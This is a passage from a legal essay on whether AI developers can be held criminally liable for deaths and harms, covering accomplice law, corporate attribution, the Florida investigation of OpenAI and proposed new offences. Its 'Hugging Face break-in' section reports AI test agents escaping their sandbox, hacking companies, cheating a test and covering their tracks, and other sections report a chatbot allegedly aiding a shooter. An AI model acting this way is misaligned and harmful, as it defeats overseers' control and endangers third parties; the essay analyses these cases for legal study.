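New York's civil courts have accepted a similar argument. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine to speed up production, and a worker injured his hand. The manufacturer knew that this customer was altering its machines. The state's highest court still held that the manufacturer was not responsible for a customer destroying a key safety feature, however foreseeable that was. But in *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), the same court let a worker's claim over a forklift with a removable overhead guard go forward, because a jury could find that the manufacturer had deliberately made the forklift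 usable without the guard.

Open weights are more like the forklift, because companies publish them partly so that other people can alter them. The engineers in Case B had also warned that the refusals would not last, so the removal of those refusals was hardly unexpected. The answer would be different if the refusals had survived months of attacks by outside experts and the killer had used a technique nobody knew about.

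Disabling the filter may not matter much to causation, because the killer's decision to murder sixty people was a far more important choice. If that decision does not break the chain of causation, disabling a filter beforehand will not either. The refusals matter more to complicity, since a company that trains its model not to help murderers plainly does not want to help them.

### What an accomplice must intend

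A person can be an accomplice to a crime that would have succeeded without their help. In 1894 the Alabama Supreme Court removed a judge named Tally from office for his part in a murder. Four of his relatives by marriage were pursuing a man, and someone sent the man a telegram to warn him. Tally telegraphed the operator not to deliver it. The court held that making the killing easier was enough to make Tally an accomplice, even if the man would have died anyway.

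The prosecutor must prove that the accomplice wanted the crime to happen, or at least meant to help it. Judge Learned Hand gave the standard American account in *United States v. Peoni* (1938). Joseph Peoni sold counterfeit banknotes in the Bronx to a man who resold them. Peoni must have known that somebody would try to pass them, but the court held that he was not an accomplice to the last buyer's possession of them. Hand wrote that an accomplice has to take part in the crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about". The managers in Case B are in a better position than Peoni because their product, unlike his, has lawful uses.

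Under section 2.06 of the *Model Penal Code*, an accomplice must have the purpose of promoting or facilitating the offence. English law requires an intention to assist or encourage the crime. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court held that a jury may treat foresight of the crime as evidence of that intention, but that foresight is not enough by itself.

Some places have lesser offences for people who knowingly help with a crime without wanting it to succeed. In New York, a person commits criminal facilitation if he gives someone the means to commit a crime, believing that the recipient probably intends to commit one, and the recipient then does so. The maximum sentence is 15 years if the crime is murder. In England, a person commits an offence under section 45 of the Serious Crime Act 2007 if he does something capable of assisting a crime, believing that somebody will commit the crime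 and that his act will assist it. These offences would suit a developer that kept serving a user after realising what the user was planning. They are much less useful against a developer that thinks one unknown person among millions might misuse its model.

### Backpage and FedEx

Backpage was a classified advertising website whose adult section mostly advertised prostitution. Its chief executive, Carl Ferrer, admitted this when he pleaded guilty in 2018. Prosecutors accused other executives of having staff delete words that openly offered sex for money and then publish the rest of the advertisement. In 2023 a jury convicted two of them of conspiring to facilitate prostitution, among other crimes, and a judge later sentenced each to ten years in prison. The jury convicted a founder, Michael Lacey, of only one count of money laundering and could not agree on most of the other charges. Even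 though the business depended so heavily on crime, some jurors wanted more evidence of what each defendant intended.

Earlier state charges against Ferrer and Backpage's founders had been hindered by section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that protects websites from state liability for material written by others. OpenAI would have more difficulty using that law as a defense to a state prosecution over ChatGPT's answers, because ChatGPT generates them itself.

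The FedEx case went much worse for prosecutors. In 2014 a federal grand jury indicted the company for conspiring with illegal online pharmacies whose pills it delivered. Officials had warned FedEx about such pharmacies for years, and couriers had reported customers stopping delivery vans to demand packages. FedEx replied that it carried millions of sealed parcels a day and had repeatedly asked the government for a list of the illegal pharmacies. The government dropped every charge in June 2016, a few days into the trial, and the judge, Charles Breyer, said FedEx was factually innocent.

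Backpage's executives knew which advertisements were for prostitution and edited them, whereas FedEx knew that some of its customers were criminals but offered them the same service as everyone else. Most AI developers are more like FedEx. A developer would be more like Backpage if it found that a group of users was planning attacks and rewrote its filters so that they could carry on without attracting attention.

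The Supreme Court drew a similar distinction in a civil case, *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). The family of a man murdered in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for aiding and abetting the attack. The companies knew the group used their services, and their algorithms recommended its posts. The Court unanimously rejected the claim, holding that aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". It drew on criminal law in finding the companies' relationship with the group too distant and passive to meet that standard.

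*Taamneh* gives AI developers a good argument but not complete protection. The Court suggested that a supplier might be liable if it sold something very dangerous to a terrorist group or provided services to the group in an unusual way. It cited a 1943 case in which a drug company had sold vast quantities of morphine to a small-town doctor. A chatbot that writes a plan tailored to a person's attack also contributes more than a website that displays the attacker's posts.

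The US Justice Department has signalled that it will be cautious about prosecuting developers for what others do with their tools. In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of its Criminal Division, told a cryptocurrency conference in Wyoming that the developer of a neutral tool, with no criminal intent, should generally not be responsible for someone else's misuse of it. Two weeks earlier, a jury had convicted Roman Storm, a developer of the cryptocurrency service Tornado Cash, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. Galeotti was describing how federal prosecutors would use their discretion, and state prosecutors, who bring most American homicide cases, do not have to follow his policy.

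### The criminal investigation in Florida

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed Robert Morales and Tiru Chabba at Florida State University in Tallahassee and wounded six others. Prosecutors charged a student, Phoenix Ikner, with murder and said they would seek the death penalty. On 21 April 2026 Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI after prosecutors read Ikner's conversations with ChatGPT. His office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) quotes him as saying "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder".

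The Florida Attorney General's Office described the conversations in more detail in a civil lawsuit six weeks later. Its *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Ikner asked how many people he would have to kill to become notorious, when the student union was busiest and what would happen if there were a mass shooting at the university. ChatGPT allegedly told him how a shooting with fewer victims could make national news. Minutes before the attack, it allegedly explained how to operate the handgun.

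Uthmeier's theory is that OpenAI may be a "principal". In Florida, a person who aids, abets or counsels a crime is as guilty as the person who carries it out. The hardest part of the theory is intent, which the announcement did not mention. Florida's standard jury instructions require that the helper consciously intended the crime to be committed. A librarian who told Ikner when the student union was busiest would be innocent unless she knew about his plan and meant to help. If she had answered all his questions, a jury might infer both.

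In *Who's guilty when AI helps kill?*, Sheppard (2026), who teaches criminal law, finds it easy to see how a person who gave ChatGPT's answers could be an accomplice. But ChatGPT is not a person, and it is hard to imagine that anyone at OpenAI wanted the shooting to happen. Sheppard asks whether existing ideas of liability are adequate when a technology helps with a violent crime and no human intended it to. Prosecutors cannot establish intent by combining the chatbot's answers with its makers' general knowledge that criminals use it, because neither amounts to an intention to help Ikner.

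OpenAI said that it bore no responsibility and had proactively shared information with the police. *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible* (Schneider, 2026) reports that its spokeswoman, Kate Waters, said ChatGPT had given factual answers widely available in public sources and had not encouraged anything illegal. If the information was easy to find elsewhere, prosecutors would struggle to prove that the shooting would not have happened without ChatGPT. Tally's case shows that this would not defeat the principal theory, but it would be a serious obstacle to any charge of causing the deaths. Waters's description also fits instructions for a handgun better than advice about what makes a shooting newsworthy.

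The subpoenas suggest that prosecutors may be considering more than complicity. Prosecutors asked OpenAI for its policies and training materials on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, its rules on reporting crimes to the police, and its organisation charts for three dates, the last being the day of the shooting. These documents could show who at OpenAI was responsible for handling dangerous conversations and what those people knew. That would be useful for a charge of manslaughter by culpable negligence, which does not require an intention to help the gunman. Prosecutors would then have to show that his decision to kill was foreseeable. Unless somebody at OpenAI had seen his conversations in time, they would have no evidence comparable to the warnings the Crumbleys received.

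Uthmeier may have doubts about the existing law himself, since he has proposed new criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in crimes (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). He was also running for election in November 2026, which gave him a political reason to announce a prominent investigation. On 29 September, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) still described the inquiry as one into possible criminal charges.

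### Florida's civil lawsuits

Victims' families have sued OpenAI in federal court. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what Ikner was planning and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also argues that ChatGPT is not a product, and that a chatbot's maker is not liable when a criminal uses factual information (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). One victim's widow has replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Carter lost her free-speech argument, but she had told Roy to get back into the truck, whereas ChatGPT is not accused of telling Ikner to shoot anyone.

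The state's lawsuit, filed on 1 June 2026, avoids most of these problems. It accuses OpenAI and Sam Altman of deceiving consumers about ChatGPT's safety and of creating a public nuisance, so the state does not have to prove that anyone meant to help a killer. It calls Altman's conduct reckless and accuses him of "utter disregard for the risk to human life", language that would suit a homicide indictment. Uthmeier said the defendants could owe billions of dollars in penalties. NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses* reports OpenAI's reply that it had built protections for minors into its products. Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports that a federal judge returned the case to the state courts in September because it rested on state consumer law.

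On 28 September the state asked the court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI developing new models without independent safety guardrails. It also wanted the court to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT and stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations to keep people engaged, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). In the motion, the state quotes AI leaders who have called for enforced slowdowns and argues that OpenAI's executives "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". It also calls OpenAI "the greatest public nuisance ever created by the hand of man", as Slashdot reports in *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026).

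Much of the motion is about OpenAI's own agents, including their attack on Hugging Face and their attempts to hack US government websites. If an agent hacks a water company unprompted, there is no criminal user whose free choice might break the chain of causation. The state would still have to show that OpenAI was at fault, but it could avoid the hardest part of the Ikner case. An injunction would also apply to future models, whereas a conviction over the shooting would punish OpenAI for what an old model did.

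### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, most of them at a school. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June over conversations about violence. It considered telling the police but decided she did not pose a credible and imminent threat.

Lawsuits filed in September accuse OpenAI of knowing that the Tumbler Ridge shooter was planning an attack and making a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities (Bloomberg, 2026, *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School*). They also allege that the company's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled recommendations to call the police. OpenAI denies this (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death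 Lawsuits* (Dupré, 2026) counts 30 new suits over the shooting. British Columbia has also sued (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

If the allegations are true, OpenAI's position was closer to the Crumbleys' than it was in the Florida case, because its staff had discussed one particular user before she killed anyone. But a criminal charge would be for a failure to act. Under Canada's Criminal Code, an omission can be criminal negligence only if the defendant had a legal duty to act, and Canada has no general duty to report a stranger's plans. OpenAI would not be an accomplice either, because the Code requires an accomplice to act, or fail to act, "for the purpose of aiding" the crime. An executive who stayed silent to protect the company's image would not have had that purpose.

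It would also be hard to prove that a call to the police would have prevented an attack eight months later. And a ban does not show that the company expected a killing. Suppose a company bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent conversations, and five of the users later attack someone. Only 1 in 2,000 banned users would be an attacker, so if the company reported them all, 9,995 of the 10,000 reports would be about people who never attacked anyone. What Van Rootselaar wrote, and what the staff who reviewed it thought she would do, would be far better evidence of what the company expected than the ban.

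### Case B

The managers in Case B are not accomplices to murder. They did not know the killer, did not want him to succeed and had trained the model to refuse people like him. Charges for the lesser offences in New York and England would fail too, because the managers thought an attack was possible but did not believe they were probably helping a murderer.

For manslaughter, the prosecutor must first prove factual causation. Suppose that in the company's experiment, 40% of volunteers with the model produced a workable plan, compared with 4% of those with only the internet. If the same rates applied to would-be killers, about 36 of every 40 who succeeded with the model would have failed without it, so there would be a 90% chance that the model made the difference. In *R v Broughton*, a 90% chance was not enough for a conviction. The prosecutor would therefore need evidence about the particular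 killer, such as computer files showing that he had failed for two years and then solved the problem in a week with the model. Even those files might not be enough if an equally helpful model had been available elsewhere.

In England, the prosecution would almost certainly fail because the killer made a free, deliberate and informed decision. In Michigan, the managers could point out that they had no warning about him, and a court would probably apply the usual rule that another person's crime breaks the chain of causation. Prosecutors would have a better chance in a state that had adopted the *Model Penal Code*, because the deaths were the kind of harm the managers' own tests had revealed, and the managers expected people to be able to remove the refusals. A judge might let a jury decide whether the killings were too remote, but an acquittal is the most likely result because the managers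 thought an attack was very unlikely and a stranger chose to carry it out.

Suppose instead that the killer had emailed the managers his plan before the release, and they had believed him and published the weights anyway. They still would not have wanted the attack, so they would probably not be accomplices to murder under the Code. But they could be guilty of criminal facilitation in New York and of assisting a crime under section 45 in England. A charge of reckless manslaughter would also become realistic in much of the United States, because their warning would have been more explicit than the Crumbleys'.

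## Convicting companies and executives, and the new offences proposed

A prosecutor who cannot prove that any one manager is criminally responsible for a death may want to charge the company. A company can notice a risk only through its people, so criminal courts rely on corporate attribution, the rules that determine whose acts and states of mind count as the company's.

### Whose acts count as the company's

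The US federal rule on corporate criminal liability comes from *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909). An assistant traffic manager had given sugar shippers secret discounts, which a federal statute prohibited, and a jury convicted both him and the railway. The railway argued that its $108,000 fine punished innocent shareholders. The Supreme Court replied that corporations carried on most of the country's business, and that Congress could hardly control them if they were immune from criminal punishment.

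Under the modern version of the rule, a company is guilty if an employee commits a crime within the scope of his job and at least partly for the company's benefit. This applies even if the employee is junior or disobeying orders. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a purchasing agent in Portland threatened to stop buying from a supplier, although his manager had told him not to. An appeal court upheld the hotel chain's conviction.

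Many states have a narrower rule. Under section 2.07 of the *Model Penal Code*, a company is guilty of an offence such as manslaughter only if its board or a "high managerial agent" authorised, committed or recklessly tolerated it. A high managerial agent is someone whose duties are so important that his conduct can fairly be taken to represent company policy. The head of product in Case A would probably qualify because he decides when the chatbot launches, but the testers would not.

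English law used to be narrower still. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a supermarket charged full price for washing powder it had advertised at a discount, because the shop's manager had failed to check the shelves. The House of Lords held that the manager of one shop among hundreds was too junior for his failure to count as Tesco's. In 2023 Parliament widened the rule for fraud and other economic crimes, so that a company is guilty if a senior manager commits the offence while acting within their authority. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) describes this as the general English test.

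### When no one person knows enough

Suppose in Case A a tester knows the chatbot sometimes encourages suicide, a customer-service agent knows many suicidal people use it, and an engineer knows the fix is late. None of them has told the others. Together they know everything a prosecutor would need to prove, but perhaps none of them has consciously disregarded a serious risk of death.

American courts have sometimes combined what different employees knew when deciding what a company knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank failed to report the withdrawals as the law required. The trial judge told jurors that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew, and a federal appeal court approved that instruction.

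The highest court in Massachusetts refused to do the same for manslaughter in *Commonwealth v. Life Care Centers of America* (2010). A nursing-home resident left through the front door in her wheelchair and died after falling down the steps. Her doctor had ordered her to wear a device that would have set off an alarm, but staff had left the order out of her treatment records. The court held that the company could not be guilty unless at least one employee was. This makes sense if recklessness means consciously disregarding a danger, because when three people each know one harmless-looking fact, none of them has disregarded a danger. It also means that poor internal communication may make a company harder to convict.

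### Corporate manslaughter in the United Kingdom

In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but the manslaughter case against the operator collapsed in 1990. The judge would not let prosecutors add several people's failings together, and they could not show that anyone senior enough to represent the company had been grossly negligent.

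The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 removed the need to show that an individual manager was guilty before convicting a company over a death. A company is guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and is a gross breach of a duty of care that it owed the victim. The way senior managers ran those activities must be a substantial element in the breach. The duties covered include those owed when supplying goods or services, even free ones. A foreign company can be guilty if the fatal harm happens in the United Kingdom.

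If the man in Case A had lived in Leeds, an English prosecutor could therefore rely on the decision to launch, the slow fix and the lack of monitoring, even if a different manager was responsible for each. She would still have to make the jury sure that these failures caused his death, and causation was the weakest part of the case against the head of product.

The penalties are an unlimited fine, an order to correct the failings and an order to publicise the conviction. Nobody can be imprisoned under the Act, and prosecutors cannot charge managers as accomplices to the company's offence. Cotswold Geotechnical Holdings was the first company convicted, in 2011, after an unsupported pit collapsed and killed a young geologist. The judge fined it £385,000. The company had eight employees and would not have been hard to convict under the old law, because its director ran almost everything himself.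 An AI developer with thousands of staff is closer to the kind of company Parliament meant the Act to reach.

### Executives who did not know

Under some American statutes, an executive can be guilty of a crime he neither committed nor knew about. Joseph Dotterweich ran a small company in Buffalo that bought drugs from manufacturers and repackaged them under its own label. Some of its products were mislabelled or weaker than they should have been. The jury convicted him but not the company, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction five to four in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). The majority accepted that this was harsh, but thought it better to put the risk on a person who could at least try to protect consumers than on consumers who could not protect themselves.

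In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Court applied the same principle to the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees. Inspectors had found rats in its Baltimore warehouse, and John Park was fined $250. He said he had delegated the problem to people he trusted, but he had also received a letter from the government about it. The Court held that an executive is guilty if he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so, although he can defend himself by showing that he was powerless.

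The punishment can be more severe. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month jail sentences for Jack and Peter DeCoster, whose company had sold eggs that caused a national outbreak of salmonella. Neither had admitted knowing the eggs were contaminated.

The doctrine would remove most of the difficulty of proving what an AI executive knew, but it applies only to certain statutes that protect the public, chiefly the one on food and drugs, and not to manslaughter. Congress could pass a similar statute for AI. The analogy with food is imperfect, though, because Park knew how to get rid of rats, whereas an AI executive may have full authority over the company and still not know how to stop a model from misbehaving.

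### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents with some of their safeguards reduced. The agents escaped from their closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face and at least one other company. As Slabe recounts, they were trying to cheat on the test and cover their tracks. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated and found that about 700 agents had taken part. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot". Anthropic then checked its own tests and found three intrusions it had not noticed, and Meta made a similar disclosure.

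A person who broke into another company's computers to cheat on a test would be committing a crime. But the usual computer-crime offences require intentional access, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have meant the agents to break in. The agents themselves cannot be defendants, and the American rule that attributes employees' acts to their company does not cover AI agents, because they are not employees. Slabe calls the attack criminal in substance but unreachable in law. Hugging Face formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage rather than suing.

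The gap in existing criminal law is narrower for deaths than for computer intrusions. If the agents had disabled a hospital's ventilators, a manslaughter prosecutor would have needed to show only that some person had been reckless or grossly negligent about a risk of death, not that anyone intended the intrusion. New offences would matter most where the existing crime requires intent, or where many people at the company were each slightly careless but none was careless enough to be guilty.

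### Treating the AI as an employee

The law professor Mihailis Diamantis would keep existing crimes as they are but change the rule for attributing conduct to companies, so that the whole criminal code applies to what corporate AI systems do. If a firm controls an AI system and benefits from what it does, the system's conduct would count as the firm's, just as an employee's does. A court would infer the guilty state of mind from patterns in the system's harmful behaviour.

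Slabe admires this solution but has three objections. The firm's precautions would not affect its guilt, because attribution only determines who did the act. A pattern of behaviour may be difficult and expensive to prove. Prosecutors would also have to fit a machine's conduct into offences written for people.

The break-in would also be hard to attribute to OpenAI. An employee's crime counts as the company's only if he meant to benefit the company, and agents that cheat on their maker's test are defeating the purpose of the test. A court could reply that OpenAI benefits from testing in general, but by that reasoning almost everything an AI system does in a company would be for the company's benefit.

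### Failing to prevent harm

Slabe, a lawyer who helped to introduce workplace manslaughter offences in Australia, would create a new offence for companies. The prosecution would have to prove that:

1. conduct by an AI system caused harm above a threshold set by statute;
2. the defendant developed the system and deployed it, either publicly or internally.

The company would then be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent such harm. The prosecution would not have to prove that the AI system, or any person, knew or intended anything.

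Slabe models his offence on a British failure-to-prevent offence. Under section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, a large organisation is guilty if someone associated with it commits fraud to benefit it, unless it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Britain has similar offences for bribery and tax evasion. Slabe's version goes further because it may apply even when no person is guilty, whereas the British prosecutor must prove that a person committed fraud.

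The offence fits the Hugging Face break-in well because it covers internal deployment. OpenAI would have had to prove that its test environment was reasonably secure for agents with reduced safeguards. Slabe thinks such a trial would be valuable in itself, because a court would examine the company's safeguards in public. After a conviction, the court could also order the company to withdraw a model or to build a compliance programme under supervision.

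The proposal is less clear about a company like the one in Case B. Publishing weights counts as deployment, and Slabe's defence refers to a system "materially assisting" harm, so he evidently has users' crimes in mind. But a statute would have to specify whether a developer is responsible for a copy that a stranger has retrained. It would also have to address a bank that builds its chatbot on someone else's model, because the bank deployed the system but did not develop it.

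### Liability without fault

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) considers AI agents that commit crimes by hiring people through gig-work platforms. The person who buys a van or delivers a parcel may not know that it is for a robbery. Krook works through five scenarios with four possible culprits in each, and finds clear liability in only one of the 20 combinations and no liability in nine. Five of those nine concern the AI agent itself, and Krook rejects the idea of convicting AI agents, so the count overstates the gap in liability.

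He makes two main proposals for developers. One borrows an idea from Australian company law, that a company's state of mind can be found in its systems. In *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024), a civil case, a college had removed checks that protected students from enrolling in courses they did not want. Australia's High Court attributed the resulting misconduct to the college because senior people had authorised the system that produced it. Under the proposal, a developer that did hardly any safety testing could count as reckless even if none of its employees was. This would solve the problem in *Life Care*, though it stretches the word "reckless" well beyond its usual meaning.

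Krook also proposes strict liability offences for AI agents that cause systemic harm, meaning harm to a whole society or economy. He compares them to the offences, which require no proof of fault, for factories that let chemicals into rivers. He does not name a penalty. He concedes that strict liability may be hard to justify in practice, because people still find ways round AI safeguards after more than twenty years of research on such attacks.

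### Florida's plan and the bills on suicide

On 8 September 2026, Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, proposed criminal penalties for companies whose AI systems participate in crimes. He is already investigating OpenAI over a mass shooting. The plan would cover any company that owns, controls or distributes such a system, including companies with practical control over its training or safety settings. The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) quotes him as saying, "The company that built it is not a bystander". The penalties would include fines, payments to victims and court-ordered monitoring. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* adds that a court could suspend a company's activity in the state.

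Uthmeier did not publish the full text of the plan or say what a company would have to know or intend to be guilty. If prosecutors had to prove that the company meant to help the criminal, the law would add little to the existing rules on accomplices. If they did not have to prove any fault, a company that had done everything possible to stop a killer could be guilty because he got one useful answer from its AI system. Florida's legislature will not consider the plan until its regular session in March 2027 unless it holds a special session before then.

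Most legislation about chatbots and suicide relies on civil penalties. The Florida House of Representatives' *HB 659* (2026), as filed, requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for suicidal users. It treats a violation as an unfair or deceptive practice, enforced by a civil action after the company has had 30 days to correct the problem.

The federal GUARD Act is an exception. It would ban AI companions for minors and create criminal liability for companies, as Reader Supported News' *Bernie Sanders Criticizes AI as ‘the Most Consequential Technology in Humanity’* notes. Under the version senators introduced in October 2025, a person who makes a chatbot available, knowing or recklessly disregarding that it encourages suicide, would face a fine of up to $100,000 per offence. The prosecutor would not have to prove that anybody died or that the chatbot caused a death. That would remove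 the hardest part of Case A, but the fine is trivial for a large AI company.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose much heavier penalties. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders announced their bill on 3 September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and they unveiled it on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that violators could face up to 20 years in prison in some cases. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar released before the final text, also promises a "corporate death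 penalty", which the news site MeriTalk explains as dissolving the company and revoking its charter.

The bill would punish people for making or having a system, whether or not it has hurt anyone. It would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying superintelligence, or a system with any of six "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations.

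Reason points out that the bill's sponsors have said existing models "can automate research to build smarter AI". If so, the bill would ban products already in use. The company in Case C, which used its model for three months to write code and run experiments, might be guilty before its employees wrote down any estimate of the danger. A prosecutor would not need to prove how likely a catastrophe was, which is the main obstacle to a charge of reckless endangerment.

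The bill had not become law by November 2026, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Casar has said he would then prioritize a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI.

The proposals differ most in how much a prosecutor would have to prove about fault:

| Proposal | Conduct | Fault | Defendant | Defence | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
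| Diamantis | Any existing crime, with the AI's acts counted as the firm's | As the crime requires, inferred from the AI's behaviour | Firm that controls and benefits from the AI | As for the existing crime | As for the existing crime |
| Slabe | AI causes harm above a threshold | None to prove | Company that developed and deployed the AI | Company proves reasonable precautions | Conviction, supervision, withdrawal of the model |
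| Krook (strict liability) | AI causes systemic harm | None | Developer | None set out | None named |
| Florida plan | AI participates in a crime | Not specified | Company that owns, controls or distributes the AI | Not specified | Fine, restitution, monitoring, suspension |
| GUARD Act | Offering a chatbot that encourages suicide | Knowledge or recklessness | Whoever makes it available | No knowledge or recklessness | Fine |
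| Superintelligence ban | Developing, possessing, funding or deploying a banned system | Recklessness can be enough | Individuals and companies | No recklessness or intent | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution promised |

### Fair notice and old conduct

People are entitled to know what is criminal before they do it. The US Constitution and Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights both prohibit retroactive criminal laws. A new offence passed in 2027 could not apply to the Hugging Face break-in of 2026. It could apply to a company that kept an older chatbot running after the law came into force, because each day of service is new conduct. A company that had published a model's weights before then would probably not be liable under the new law, since its last relevant act was already over.

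Courts must also be careful about extending criminal statutes. In *Bouie v. City of Columbia* (1964), two Black students had refused to leave a lunch counter in South Carolina. The state's trespass statute covered entering after a warning, but its courts extended it to staying after one. The US Supreme Court overturned the convictions because the students could not have foreseen this. If a judge, rather than a legislature, first decided that an AI agent counts as an employee, the company in that case could make a similar argument. The argument would be much weaker against an ordinary manslaughter prosecution of a developer, because manslaughter has always covered deaths caused with new inventions, such as the car, without needing a special statute.

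Vague wording can also deprive people of notice of what the law prohibits. The superintelligence bill defines a precursor trait as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and Reason complains that the bill mentions recursive self-improvement without defining it. Engineers could disagree about whether a tool "greatly" accelerates research. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. A court given that figure would still have to decide whether doubling counts as "greatly".

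The sponsors can reply that the word "automate" is plainer and that the bill lists the traits. But the more clearly that list covers today's models, the more drastic the ban becomes, so the reply strengthens Reason's other complaint even as it shows that the bill gives better notice of what is banned.

Supporters of Slabe's offence can point out that criminal law has long used words such as "reasonable". In *Nash v. United States* (1913), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the law is full of cases where "a man's fate depends on his estimating rightly" some matter of degree. Courts also tolerate more vagueness in laws aimed at businesses, which can pay for legal advice. Official guidance on what counts as a reasonable precaution would help smaller developers, who cannot afford as many lawyers.

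### Who has to prove what

Slabe describes his offence as "a negligence offense with the onus of persuasion reversed". He thinks the burden should fall on the company because it has the evidence. But if the offence is meant to punish fault, requiring the defendant to disprove fault seems to evade *In re Winship*, which requires the prosecution to prove every element beyond a reasonable doubt.

The Supreme Court has given legislatures considerable room to make defendants prove a defence. In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), it allowed the state to require a man accused of murder to prove that he had acted under extreme emotional disturbance, because this was a separate defence and not part of the crime. Congress could likewise define Slabe's crime as causing harm with an AI system, and make reasonable precautions a defence that the company must prove. A company would object that failing to take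 precautions is still the essential element of the crime, and that Congress had only reworded the statute to avoid having to prove it. That objection would be more persuasive if the offence carried prison terms.

English courts already accept a similar arrangement. An employer charged with failing to protect its workers has to prove that it did everything reasonably practicable. The Court of Appeal held in *Davies v Health and Safety Executive* (2002) that this burden was compatible with the right to a fair trial.

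The burden of proof matters most in close cases. If jurors think there is a 40% chance that a company's precautions were reasonable, that is enough doubt to acquit it of an ordinary negligence offence. They should convict it under Slabe's rule, which requires the company to show that its precautions were more likely reasonable than not.

### Speech

The First Amendment protects most speech, including much that is dangerous. William Melchert-Dinkel, a Minnesota nurse, posed online as a suicidal young woman and urged people to kill themselves, and two did. In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), the Minnesota Supreme Court struck down the parts of the state's law that prohibited encouraging or advising suicide. It upheld the ban on assisting suicide and allowed prosecutors to rely on speech that gave another person the means or instructions for suicide. A statute that punishes companies whose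 chatbots "encourage" suicide could face the same challenge.

Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In 2025, the Florida judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* let a mother's lawsuit over her son's suicide go forward, and said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected. Users may also have a right to receive information, regardless of who or what writes it.

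Slabe's offence would be easier to defend than a ban on particular statements, because it punishes a company for poor precautions whatever the harmful output says. That argument works well for agents that break into computers, but it is weaker when an AI system did harm only by telling somebody something, because the company could have avoided that harm only by suppressing the answer.

### Convicting careful firms

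Suppose a very careful developer reduces the chance of a fatal failure to one in 10 million per user per year. With 200 million users, it should still expect 20 deaths a year. Under strict liability, it would be guilty over each death, and so would a competitor that had tested nothing, so a conviction would be little evidence of how either company had behaved.

Slabe accepts strict liability in tort and for minor regulatory breaches such as missing a reporting deadline. But he includes a defence mainly because he thinks that convicting a company that could prove it had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction is supposed to express. He adds that such convictions could discourage useful work. Society loses little from strict rules for moving nuclear waste, because moving it serves only one purpose, whereas AI has many beneficial uses.

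One problem with the defence is that a large company may be able to produce thousands of pages of policies and test results, and jurors may mistake this paperwork for care. Krook suggests that accepted industry practice should protect a developer only if the practice withstands logical scrutiny. This would help if judges are willing to examine the practice themselves.

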